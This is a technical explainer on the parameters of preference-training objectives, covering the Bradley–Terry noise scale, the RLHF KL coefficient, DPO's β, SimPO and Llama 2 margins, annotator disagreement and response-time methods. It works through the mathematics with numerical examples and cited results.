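# What the temperature and margin parameters in preference objectives mean

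## How preferences become a training objective, and three readings of its parameters

A newly pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, much of which uses comparisons in which people, or AI models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for learning from these comparisons. RLHF and related methods adjust the model to raise or lower the value of a formula called the training objective. The formula includes a few numbers, such as the temperature, the margin and β, that someone has to choose before training starts. Researchers have taken these numbers to express how reliable the annotators were, how much weight to give the original model, or simply how strongly to push the model during training.

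### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The label is binary, so it doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, and another annotator might have picked the other one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between two annotators of 68% in an early summarization project and 72% in OpenAI's InstructGPT work, compared with 50% for coin flips.

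Learning from choices this noisy requires some assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the reward gap, the reward of that response minus the reward of the other. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the gap into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and climbs towards 1 as z grows. With r⁺ for the reward of the chosen response and r⁻ for that of the rejected one, the model is

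P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/s).

The noise scale s sets how large a reward gap must be before choices become reliable. With a gap of 1, annotators pick the better response 98% of the time if s is 0.25, 73% if s is 1, and only 56% if s is 4. Many authors instead use the inverse, 1/s, called rationality or inverse temperature.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the logistic curve comes from adding a random error, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, to each reward before the annotator compares them. They also point out that this model treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, when annotators may want different things.

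A reward model is a network that learns these rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a language model gets a small extra layer that outputs one number per response, and training lowers the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher, and about 3.05 when it is 3 lower. The noise scale s does not appear in the formula because it is set to 1 by convention, and the network can adjust the scale of its rewards to match. Some versions subtract a margin m inside the loss, giving −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), so the gap between the rewards must be larger by m to produce the same loss. Meta's Llama 2 used a margin based on annotators' ratings of how far apart the two responses were.

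The reward model then has to shape the language model itself. In this setting the language model is a "policy", a probability distribution π over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before preference training. The usual measure of drift away from it is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which averages a log-probability difference over the responses that the trained model generates:

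KL(π‖π_ref) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the trained model's responses are typically about 22,000 times as likely under it as under the reference policy, the divergence is about 10, since e^10 is about 22,000. RLHF then maximizes reward minus a charge for drift:

average reward − λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL coefficient λ is the amount of reward that one unit of divergence must add to be worthwhile. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing divergence. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and an unrestrained policy loses its variety. Korbak and colleagues make the second point more strongly, stating that without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward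 perfectly records what people want.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy straight on the preference pairs. Its central quantity is the log-ratio gap Δ, which compares how far training has moved the chosen response with how far it has moved the rejected one:

Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)].

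The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it initially favors the rejected response. After some training, the log-probabilities are −39 and −43. The chosen response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 5, so Δ, the difference between these changes, is 6. With β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.44, and training still pushes strongly to widen the gap. With β = 0.5, the loss on the same model is about 0.05, and little of the pair's loss is left to reduce. DPO's implicit reward is β times a response's log-ratio. When β is 0.1, this reward is 0.1 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one.

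### One letter, several quantities

Here, s denotes annotator noise, λ the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning and β the DPO coefficient, whatever letters a given paper uses. Kruzhilov (2026) distinguishes the same three quantities in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (his s carries a subscript), with β = λ/s when DPO is derived from the RLHF objective.

| Scalar | Formula it belongs to | What it does there |
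|---|---|---|
| Noise scale s | σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/s) | divides the reward gap |
| Reward-model margin m | −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m) | shifts the reward gap |
| KL coefficient λ | average reward − λ · KL(π‖π_ref) | multiplies the drift |
| DPO coefficient β | −log σ(βΔ) | multiplies the log-ratio gap |
| Label-noise rate ε | −(1−ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ) | mixes in the loss for a flipped label |
| SimPO margin γ | −log σ(b·(a⁺ − a⁻) − γ) | shifts a scaled gap in average log-probability |

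In the last row, a⁺ and a⁻ are the log-probabilities per token (roughly, per word fragment) of the chosen and rejected responses. The multiplier written here as b is β in the original.

The notation conflicts in other places too. Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues both write β for the KL coefficient, which is λ here. Lambert's textbook also uses β in its chapter on DPO, but uses λ with a subscript in its chapter on regularization. Halpern and colleagues put β⁻¹ in front of the KL term, so in their survey a larger β moves the model *further* from the reference policy. A reader who compares these works without checking the formula can get the direction of an effect backwards.

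In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how well preference training serves a population whose members disagree. Each user prefers one response to another with probability σ(β × utility gap), so β is 1/s, a property of the users. A separate parameter, τ, limits drift. They call β a temperature, as Korbak and colleagues do, but the two temperatures work in opposite directions. Raising β makes choices sharper in Gölz and colleagues' work, whereas it flattens the effect of reward in Korbak and colleagues' work.

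SimPO also changes the units. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference policy from the loss and replaces a response's total log-probability with its average per token. It recommends β between 2.0 and 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, gave 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for DPO's β. The two β ranges aren't directly comparable, because SimPO's averaging divides β by the number of tokens. In a 200-token response, a SimPO β of 2 weights each token's log-probability by 0.01, a tenth of the weight it has in DPO at β = 0.1.

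The meaning of β can change even within one program. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, in the library's current documentation, describes β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". On the same page, β is the reciprocal of the margin when the user selects the hinge loss, which drops to zero once a pair is far enough apart.

### Three readings and what each predicts

On the first reading, β measures something about the annotators, so a confident, well-founded preference should get a high β and a doubtful one a low β. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a method on this idea in *SP^2DPO*. They argue that using a single β for a whole dataset assumes every pair is equally informative, although some labels mark a factual error and others a slight difference in tone. They had three language models rate 59,960 pairs from 0 to 1 on the size of the difference and on confidence that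 the label was right. The product of the two ratings sets β for that pair, on a linear scale from 0.03 to 0.3. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 gets a β of about 0.14.

He and colleagues trained four models, and on two of them their method did better than DPO with one carefully tuned β. They compared length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model. The result is compatible with the confidence reading but can't establish it, because a larger β also changes the size of the update that a pair produces, as their own gradient formula shows.

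A cleaner test would be to estimate the parameter from repeated labels, if it represents annotator confidence. If forty of fifty people prefer the chosen response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model puts the reward gap at about 1.4 times s, though it can't determine the gap and s separately. This estimate doesn't require training a language model, so the right value shouldn't depend on the length of training or on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates.

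The second reading comes from Bayesian statistics. Korbak and colleagues show that the policy which maximizes the KL-regularized objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/λ), where r is the reward of response y. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior (the belief held before seeing evidence) and the reward as the evidence. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward higher by 1, the optimal policy makes that response about 1.3 times as likely as the other when λ is 4, 2.7 times when λ is 1, and 55 times when λ is 0.25. A higher λ therefore keeps the policy closer to the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same equivalence.

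Many descriptions of DPO apply this reading to β. Lambert writes that β sets the KL divergence explicitly, because DPO steps towards the optimal solution for the given data and coefficient. If that is right, the coefficient determines where a fully trained model ends up, and measured drift should always fall as the coefficient rises. The learning rate (the size of each update step) would affect only how soon the model gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing the value.

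The parameter may instead mostly control the optimization process. Kruzhilov points out that β multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so lowering it also shrinks every update, much as a lower learning rate would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a similar suspicion about λ. After setting out the Bayesian result, it notes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training once drift reaches a chosen threshold. If this reading is right, retuning the learning rate or the training length should reproduce the parameter's effect. One test is to halve β and search for a learning rate that recovers the original model. Kruzhilov expects such retuning to recover only part of the effect.

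Margins raise the same question. Llama 2's m varies from pair to pair with the annotators' ratings, so it looks like a record of their confidence. SimPO's γ is the same for every pair and seems more like a setting to tune. Meng and colleagues justify it by analogy with classifiers, where a margin can improve performance on new data, and they report that response quality first rises and then falls as γ grows.

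The choice of reading affects practical advice. If β is the strength of a prior, someone who wants a model to stay close to its reference policy should raise it. He et al. advise the reverse, describing smaller values of β as giving softer updates and "tighter anchoring" to the reference. Although both statements concern the same loss, they could both hold in different experiments, since a run that stops early with tiny updates will stay near its starting point wherever its optimum is. A sweep over β at one learning rate and a fixed number of steps therefore can't distinguish β's effect as a prior from its effect on update size. An experimenter would have to train each run until it stops changing, or retune the learning rate at every value of β. Distinguishing either effect from annotator confidence requires repeated labels on the same pairs.

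## Reward scale and annotator noise in the Bradley–Terry model

Annotators' votes can't separate the reward gap from the noise scale s, however many are collected, because choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the reward gap divided by s.

### Deriving the choice probability

Suppose an annotator compares responses A and B, whose rewards are r_A and r_B. The annotator perceives each reward with a random error, as r_A + e_A and r_B + e_B, and picks the response with the larger sum. Economists call this a random utility model. The annotator picks A whenever e_B − e_A is smaller than r_A − r_B.

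*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes the usual assumption that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale s, which gives each error a standard deviation of about 1.28s. The difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, so it falls below z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/s)). Setting z to the reward gap, r_A − r_B, gives the Bradley–Terry probability, σ((r_A − r_B)/s).

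The preference probability depends on the rewards and the noise scale s only through the reward gap divided by s. A 73% preference fits a gap of 1 with s = 1 and a gap of 2 with s = 2 equally well. More labels on the pair make the 73% estimate more precise, but they can't determine the gap and s separately.

Labels on other pairs determine the ratios between reward gaps. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps equal s, so the gap between A and C is 2s and annotators should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A different percentage would be evidence against the model. However, even unlimited data of this kind can't determine s, so s is not identifiable from choices.

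The noise scale s is usually set to 1. This is an assumption, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists it among those that reduce a more general model to Bradley–Terry. With s set to 1, a reward model learns the reward divided by the true s, so its outputs are in units of annotator noise. If a second group of annotators had the same values but twice the noise, a model fitted to their choices would have reward gaps half as large. For a pair where the first group chose the higher-reward response 90% of the time, the second group would choose it 75% of the time.

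### Older versions of the problem

Econometricians met this problem in studies of how people choose between products or ways of travelling. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* explains that a choice model estimates every coefficient divided by the scale of the unobserved factors. For example, if a model of commuters has weights for cost and travel time, the size of each weight isn't meaningful alone, but the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight gives the amount a commuter would pay to save an hour.

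Comparisons between datasets are more likely to mislead. If every coefficient for one city is half its counterpart for another, people in the first city may care half as much about everything, or their choices may just be noisier. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test. The analyst fits both datasets with the same coefficients, except that a single multiplier scales all of those for one dataset, and checks whether this fits nearly as well as two separate models. If so, the multiplier estimates the ratio of the two noise scales. The same test could show whether expert annotators or crowdworkers are noisier, provided that both groups share the same rewards, but it would not determine s for either group.

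Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from how they behave, has a more general form of this confounding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner that maximizes a reward function produces the same behavior as one that minimizes the negative of that function. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't determine which is correct, since both are about equally simple.

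The Bradley–Terry model allows a similar reversal. A gap of −1 with s = −1 also predicts a 73% preference, as if annotators usually picked the response they liked less. Requiring s to be positive rules this out, but it is an assumption about people that the labels can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann are much less worried about rescaling, which they call unproblematic because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which outcomes it ranks higher.

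In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behavior determine the reward function, including its scale, for everything that can happen in the environment. This is consistent with the points above because the theorem takes the inverse temperature, 1/s, as given. Once s is known, the size of the reward gap can be inferred from the error rate. Noiseless comparisons leave the scale free, because an annotator who never errs picks the better option every time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 100. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on sampling every pair many times.

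A wrong guess about s does little harm if the reward is used only to rank policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that the standard noisy-choice model is robust to any error in the temperature, but not to any error in the discount rate, which sets how much future rewards count. A wrong temperature rescales the whole reward function, and the policy that maximizes r also maximizes 2r. The scale matters when the objective has another term, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, where doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ.

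### What sets the scale of a trained reward model

If a reward model had many labels for every pair and fitted the resulting percentages, its reward gaps would equal the true gaps divided by s. In most preference datasets, however, each response appears in only one pair and each pair has a single label, so every observed preference is 100% to 0%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression has no finite best fit when a model can get every example right. The loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows, to 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and 0.000006 at 12, so a network that already ranks every pair correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up all its rewards. Gölz and colleagues guarantee finite rewards by assuming that each response wins at least one comparison against every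 other response, but a dataset with one label per pair can't meet this condition.

In practice, training stops while the rewards are still finite. The reward gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as e^(−gap). If gradient descent could adjust a single gap directly, in small steps, the gap would grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and training ten times as long would add about 2.3 to it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can stop the growth altogether. In a simplified version that adds w/2 times the squared gap to the loss, the gap settles at about 1.6 when w is 0.1, 3.4 when w is 0.01 and 5.2 when w is 0.001. The label is the same in all three cases, so the differences in scale come from the penalty and not from the annotator.

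Real reward models fall between these extremes because they generalize across pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs that the network can't distinguish, each with a concise response and a wordy one, and annotators chose the concise response in 80 of them. The best fit is a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, just as if one pair had 100 labels. If the network later learns to distinguish the pairs, it can drive 80 gaps upward and 20 downward without limit. Dong and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of the features a reward model uses. When features merge several responses, the model can match only the average preference among them. The scale of a reward model therefore carries some information about annotator noise, but memorization reduces it, and the final rewards alone don't show how much remains.

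### Doubt, disagreement and mistakes

Even a well-measured percentage can arise in several ways. Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 80% of the time. Everyone may mildly prefer A and choose it with probability 0.8. Or 80% of annotators may firmly prefer A while 20% firmly prefer B. Or everyone may firmly prefer A, but a fifth of the labels are wrong, perhaps because of misclicks or a confusing interface. A Bradley–Terry fit with s = 1 gives a reward gap of 1.39 in all three cases.

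| Cause of the 80–20 split | Same person gives the same label twice | Actual preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 68% of the time | a modest gap in favor of A, for everyone |
| Disagreement | always | a large gap for A in 80% of people, for B in the rest |
| Mislabeling | 68% of the time | a large gap in favor of A, for everyone |

Two different annotators would agree 68% of the time in all three cases, so this rate alone isn't enough to distinguish doubt from disagreement or error. The summarization project that Korbak and colleagues cite had the same agreement rate. Asking the same person again separates disagreement from the other two, as long as people don't remember their first answer. Distinguishing doubt from mislabeling requires pairs with a range of quality gaps. Under pure doubt, the share of labels favoring the better response approaches 100% as the gap grows, but if 20% of labels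 are flipped at random, that share can't rise above 80%.

What a developer should do depends on the cause of the split. If it reflects disagreement, A would serve a fifth of users badly, whereas mislabeling gives no reason to offer B.

Disagreement can also make firm preferences look like indifference. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. This can happen without any noise if a third of annotators rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Reward gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, but the gaps that would fit these votes add up to about 2.08. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

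Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, a Bradley–Terry model fit to a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The score favors broadly acceptable responses, so a bland response can outrank one that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues also note that many training pipelines replace split votes with the majority's choice. This turns both 51–49 and 99–1 splits into 100–0 and discards the evidence from repeated labels about the size of the gap.

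### How much pooled comparisons can hide

Gölz and colleagues work out how much a population can lose when a training method uses only pooled choices. Each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with the same s for everyone and utilities between 0 and 1. Because the range is fixed, s determines how often a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one. If s is about 0.22, this happens 1% of the time.

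Distortion measures lost utility as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio highest, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the achievable utility. When training limits the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, the method is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

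The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (1/(2s)) · (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s)),

which is close to 1/(2s) when s is small. Besides RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this idealized setting, Gölz and colleagues analyze Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy.

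| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D², and at least about 1/s when s is small | can grow exponentially in 1/s, or without bound for some ways of pairing responses |

At s = 0.22, D is about 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees about 43% of the achievable average utility. The upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is about 5.5.

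No method can do better than D because pooled choices don't show how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a minority cares greatly about one response and the majority mildly prefers the others. For example, with s still at 0.22, suppose 19% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 81% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for each alternative. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority about 39%, which comes to 50% overall. The alternatives also split 50–50 among themselves. A has an average utility of 0.19 and the alternatives only 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes A, so no method can find it except by luck.

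Noisier users make this problem smaller. D falls from 5.0 when s is 0.1 to 1.08 when s is 1. The logistic curve is almost straight for gaps that are small compared with s, so a strong preference shifts the vote nearly in proportion to its strength. When s is small, the curve flattens out at large gaps, and a very strong preference moves the vote little more than a moderate one. This advantage of noise assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, noise also makes the percentages harder to estimate.

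RLHF does worse under a KL limit because the reward model may learn from comparisons that are barely relevant to the responses the policy can produce. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the reference policy almost never produces. The KL limit keeps the policy from producing C often, so it mostly produces one of two other responses, A or B. A tiny minority of users loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does and gets a higher reward than A. But most users prefer A to B, and A's average utility is exponentially larger.

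These are worst cases constructed for proofs, and they don't show that any deployed model has high distortion. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy, a setup that would rule out the mismatch in this example.

### Data that could separate strength from noise

Repeated labels and graded ratings (such as "slightly better" or "much better", which some reward-model losses convert into margins) both give information about the size of a reward gap. Response times are easier to collect, since an annotation tool can record them without extra work from the annotator. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options seem close.

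Psychologists formalize this with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the utility gap, with random jitter, until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b and triggers a choice. The chance of picking the better option is σ(2b × gap), so the boundary sets the noise scale, with s = 1/(2b). A more cautious person has a higher boundary and chooses more reliably. The average decision time is b · tanh(b × gap)/gap, so decision times can distinguish cases that have the same choice probabilities. For example, a gap of 1 with s = 1 and a gap of 2 with s = 2 both produce a 73% preference, but the average decision takes 0.23 time units in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

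*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to recover the average preference of anonymous annotators who disagree, even if each labels only one pair. The method first estimates the boundary from the distribution of response times, then gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time. The weighted average converges to the true average utility gap. In theory, the distortion falls to 1, compared with Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of D for choices alone.

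In simulations, Echenique and colleagues gave a Bradley–Terry estimate the true boundary, but its error still levelled off, while the error of their own method kept shrinking. They also used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 decisions, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individual estimates, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. This gain is small, and the task is far simpler than judging long texts. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the experiment doesn't test whether response times recover the scale.

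The theory is also limited by its assumption that everyone has the same boundary, and therefore the same s. It fixes the size of the jitter at 1, but doubling the jitter, the boundary and the utility gap together would leave both choices and times unchanged. The unit of utility is therefore still a convention, and utilities can be compared between people only if they share that unit.

Response times can also make learning more efficient. When almost everyone picks the same response, another label adds very little information, but decision time still varies with the size of the reward gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that, for linear reward functions, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, and that using response times makes this growth polynomial. If the boundary is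 unknown, the method learns the reward divided by the boundary, which is enough to rank responses.

Evidence from language-model data is less encouraging for response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses only the order of a strength signal. It groups comparisons within which the signal should be consistent, such as those by a single annotator, and ranks each group from strongest to weakest preference. The reward model then learns to give larger reward gaps to higher-ranked comparisons. A fixed score of zero at the bottom of every ranking pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is identical to the Bradley–Terry loss.

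In simulations where annotators differed in speed, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full set. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank notably worse, which shows that the times themselves contributed to the gain. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language-model responses with labels from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair. They used 30 random seeds and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

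The best signal was agreement among the four annotators. Training with it improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Response times performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the recorded times also included rating the strength of each preference, judging several categories and writing justifications.

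The gain from agreement shows that repeated labels contain useful information that single labels lack. It doesn't show whether a split among four votes reflects doubt, disagreement or error. The method also doesn't determine the scale of the reward, since sorting comparisons reveals only which gaps are larger than others.

Knowing which annotator made each comparison would help a developer handle disagreement. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that a developer can't identify the different types of annotator from anonymous pairwise choices, and needs rankings of at least three responses. With identities and many comparisons per person, a developer could fit a separate reward function for each annotator and average them. But each function would be measured in units of that person's noise. If two annotators had the same utilities and one had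 half the noise scale of the other, the less noisy annotator would count twice as much in the average.

One response is to estimate the noise as well. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) assigns a learnable temperature to each group of annotators with similar values and divides the reward gap by it. The reward also depends on the group, so a flexible enough network could double a group's rewards and temperature together without changing any prediction. Swait and Louviere's approach avoids this by holding the rewards fixed across groups, but then it can't represent groups that have different preferences.

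## Margins in reward-model losses

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets margins according to how Meta's annotators graded each choice: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Stronger grades get larger margins. The loss is −log σ(d − m), where d is the reward gap and m is the margin.

### How a margin changes the update

The size of this loss's slope, σ(m − d), determines how hard training pushes the gap d upward. For a pair the model already ranks correctly by 2, the push is 0.12 without a margin, 0.27 with m = 1 and 0.73 with m = 3. For a pair it ranks wrongly by 2, the push is 0.88, 0.95 and 0.99. A margin therefore mostly strengthens the push on pairs that are already in the right order and makes little difference to badly misranked ones.

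If all labels on a pair agree, no finite gap minimizes the loss, even with a margin, but the margin affects how large the gap becomes during training. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a single gap directly and reaches 4.6 with no margin. The same amount of training reaches about 5.6 with m = 1 and 7.5 with m = 3, so the margin raises the final gap by roughly m.

Conflicting labels give a finite answer. Take a constant margin, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as a common extension that ensures a minimum gap between winning and losing rewards. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, and d now stands for A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

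−p log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − m).

It is lowest where the two groups of labels push equally hard, p · σ(m − d) = (1 − p) · σ(m + d). Solving for d gives these gaps:

| Share preferring A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With no margin, 70% agreement produces a reward gap of 0.85, which the Bradley–Terry formula σ(gap) converts back to 70%. With m = 1 the gap is 1.43, which the formula would convert to 81%, and with m = 3 the result would be 96%. Reward gaps trained with a margin therefore no longer give choice probabilities. The margin also doesn't guarantee a minimum gap, since 60% agreement with m = 1 produces a gap of 0.73, which is less than m.

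Dividing all the rewards by a constant can't undo the effect of a margin, because the margin doesn't enlarge every gap by the same factor. A margin of 3 multiplies the gap at 60% agreement by 5.7 but the gap at 90% by 2.3. A margin also means that the best gaps for separate pairs may not add up. In the earlier example with preferences of 73%, 73% and 88% among three responses, the best gaps for each pair taken separately with m = 1 are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. The first two sum to 3.30 rather than 2.88, so no three rewards can produce all three gaps.

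### The missing probability

The margin loss treats σ(d − m) as the probability that an annotator picks A, and σ(−d − m) as the probability of picking B. These sum to 1 only when m is 0. With m = 1 and a reward gap d of 1.43, they are 0.61 and 0.08, which leaves 31% of the probability unassigned. With the same m and equal rewards, 46% is unassigned. The annotator has to pick A or B, so the loss isn't a likelihood for binary choices. A constant m can't be learned from the labels, because lowering m always lowers the loss, and an optimizer free to choose m would decrease it without bound.

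The formula does have a meaning if annotators can declare a tie. Rao and Kupper proposed such a model in 1967, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) gives its probabilities. In the notation used here, A wins with probability σ(d − m), B wins with probability σ(−d − m), and otherwise they tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets the threshold m as the difference in scores below which a judge can't tell two chatbots apart. A dataset that includes ties can therefore determine m, in units of annotator noise. For example, if annotators call 46% of equally good pairs a tie, m is 1.

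Most preference datasets contain only wins, and the margin loss is still incorrect when ties are dropped. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the direction of the remaining choices no longer follows a logistic curve in this model. Suppose annotators have a threshold of 1, and A wins 70% of the comparisons that aren't ties. The true gap is then 0.58, but the ordinary loss gives 0.85, and the margin loss gives 1.43 even with the correct threshold.

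Graded labels allow another interpretation of the margin m. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove that σ(d − m) is the probability that the difference between two noisy rewards exceeds m, given the same Gumbel errors that lead to the Bradley–Terry model. The margin loss is therefore the correct loss when a label means "A seemed better than B by at least m".

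Every grade except the highest implies both a lower and an upper limit on the perceived difference between two responses, but the margin loss uses only the lower limit. Suppose annotators call a response "slightly better" when the perceived difference is between 1 and 2, "better" when it is between 2 and 3, and "significantly better" above 3. If d is the model's reward gap, the probability of "slightly better" is σ(d − 1) − σ(d − 2), whereas the margin loss uses σ(d − 1) alone. When d is 6 for such a pair, the margin loss is about 0.007, so there is almost nothing to correct. The loss based on the full category is about 4.5, because a gap of 6 would rarely lead an annotator to choose "slightly better". The two losses agree only for the top grade, which has no upper limit.

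### What happened in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Touvron and colleagues compared two sets of margins against no margin in the helpfulness reward model. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as the annotator.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
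|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The largest gain in accuracy is 1.6 points, on the most distinct pairs, and the average rises by at most half a point. The large margins are three times the small ones, yet the two sets give nearly the same accuracy. If margins measured where annotators' thresholds lie, at least one set would have to be badly wrong, and we couldn't tell which from the accuracies.

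Margins changed the rewards more noticeably. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores on the test set and found that margins pushed them towards two extremes, and that large margins split them more sharply. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and recommended work on calibration. If a margin makes the rewards larger, it also weakens the KL penalty relative to them unless the developer retunes λ.

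The gain in accuracy might come from giving more weight to the pairs with the strongest grades, rather than from the margins' sizes. At a reward gap of 2, a margin of 3 makes the gradient about six times as large as it would be with no margin, so these pairs influence training more. Weighting them more heavily without a margin could have a similar effect. The comparison also lacks a constant margin of the same average size, which would have shown whether the grades mattered.

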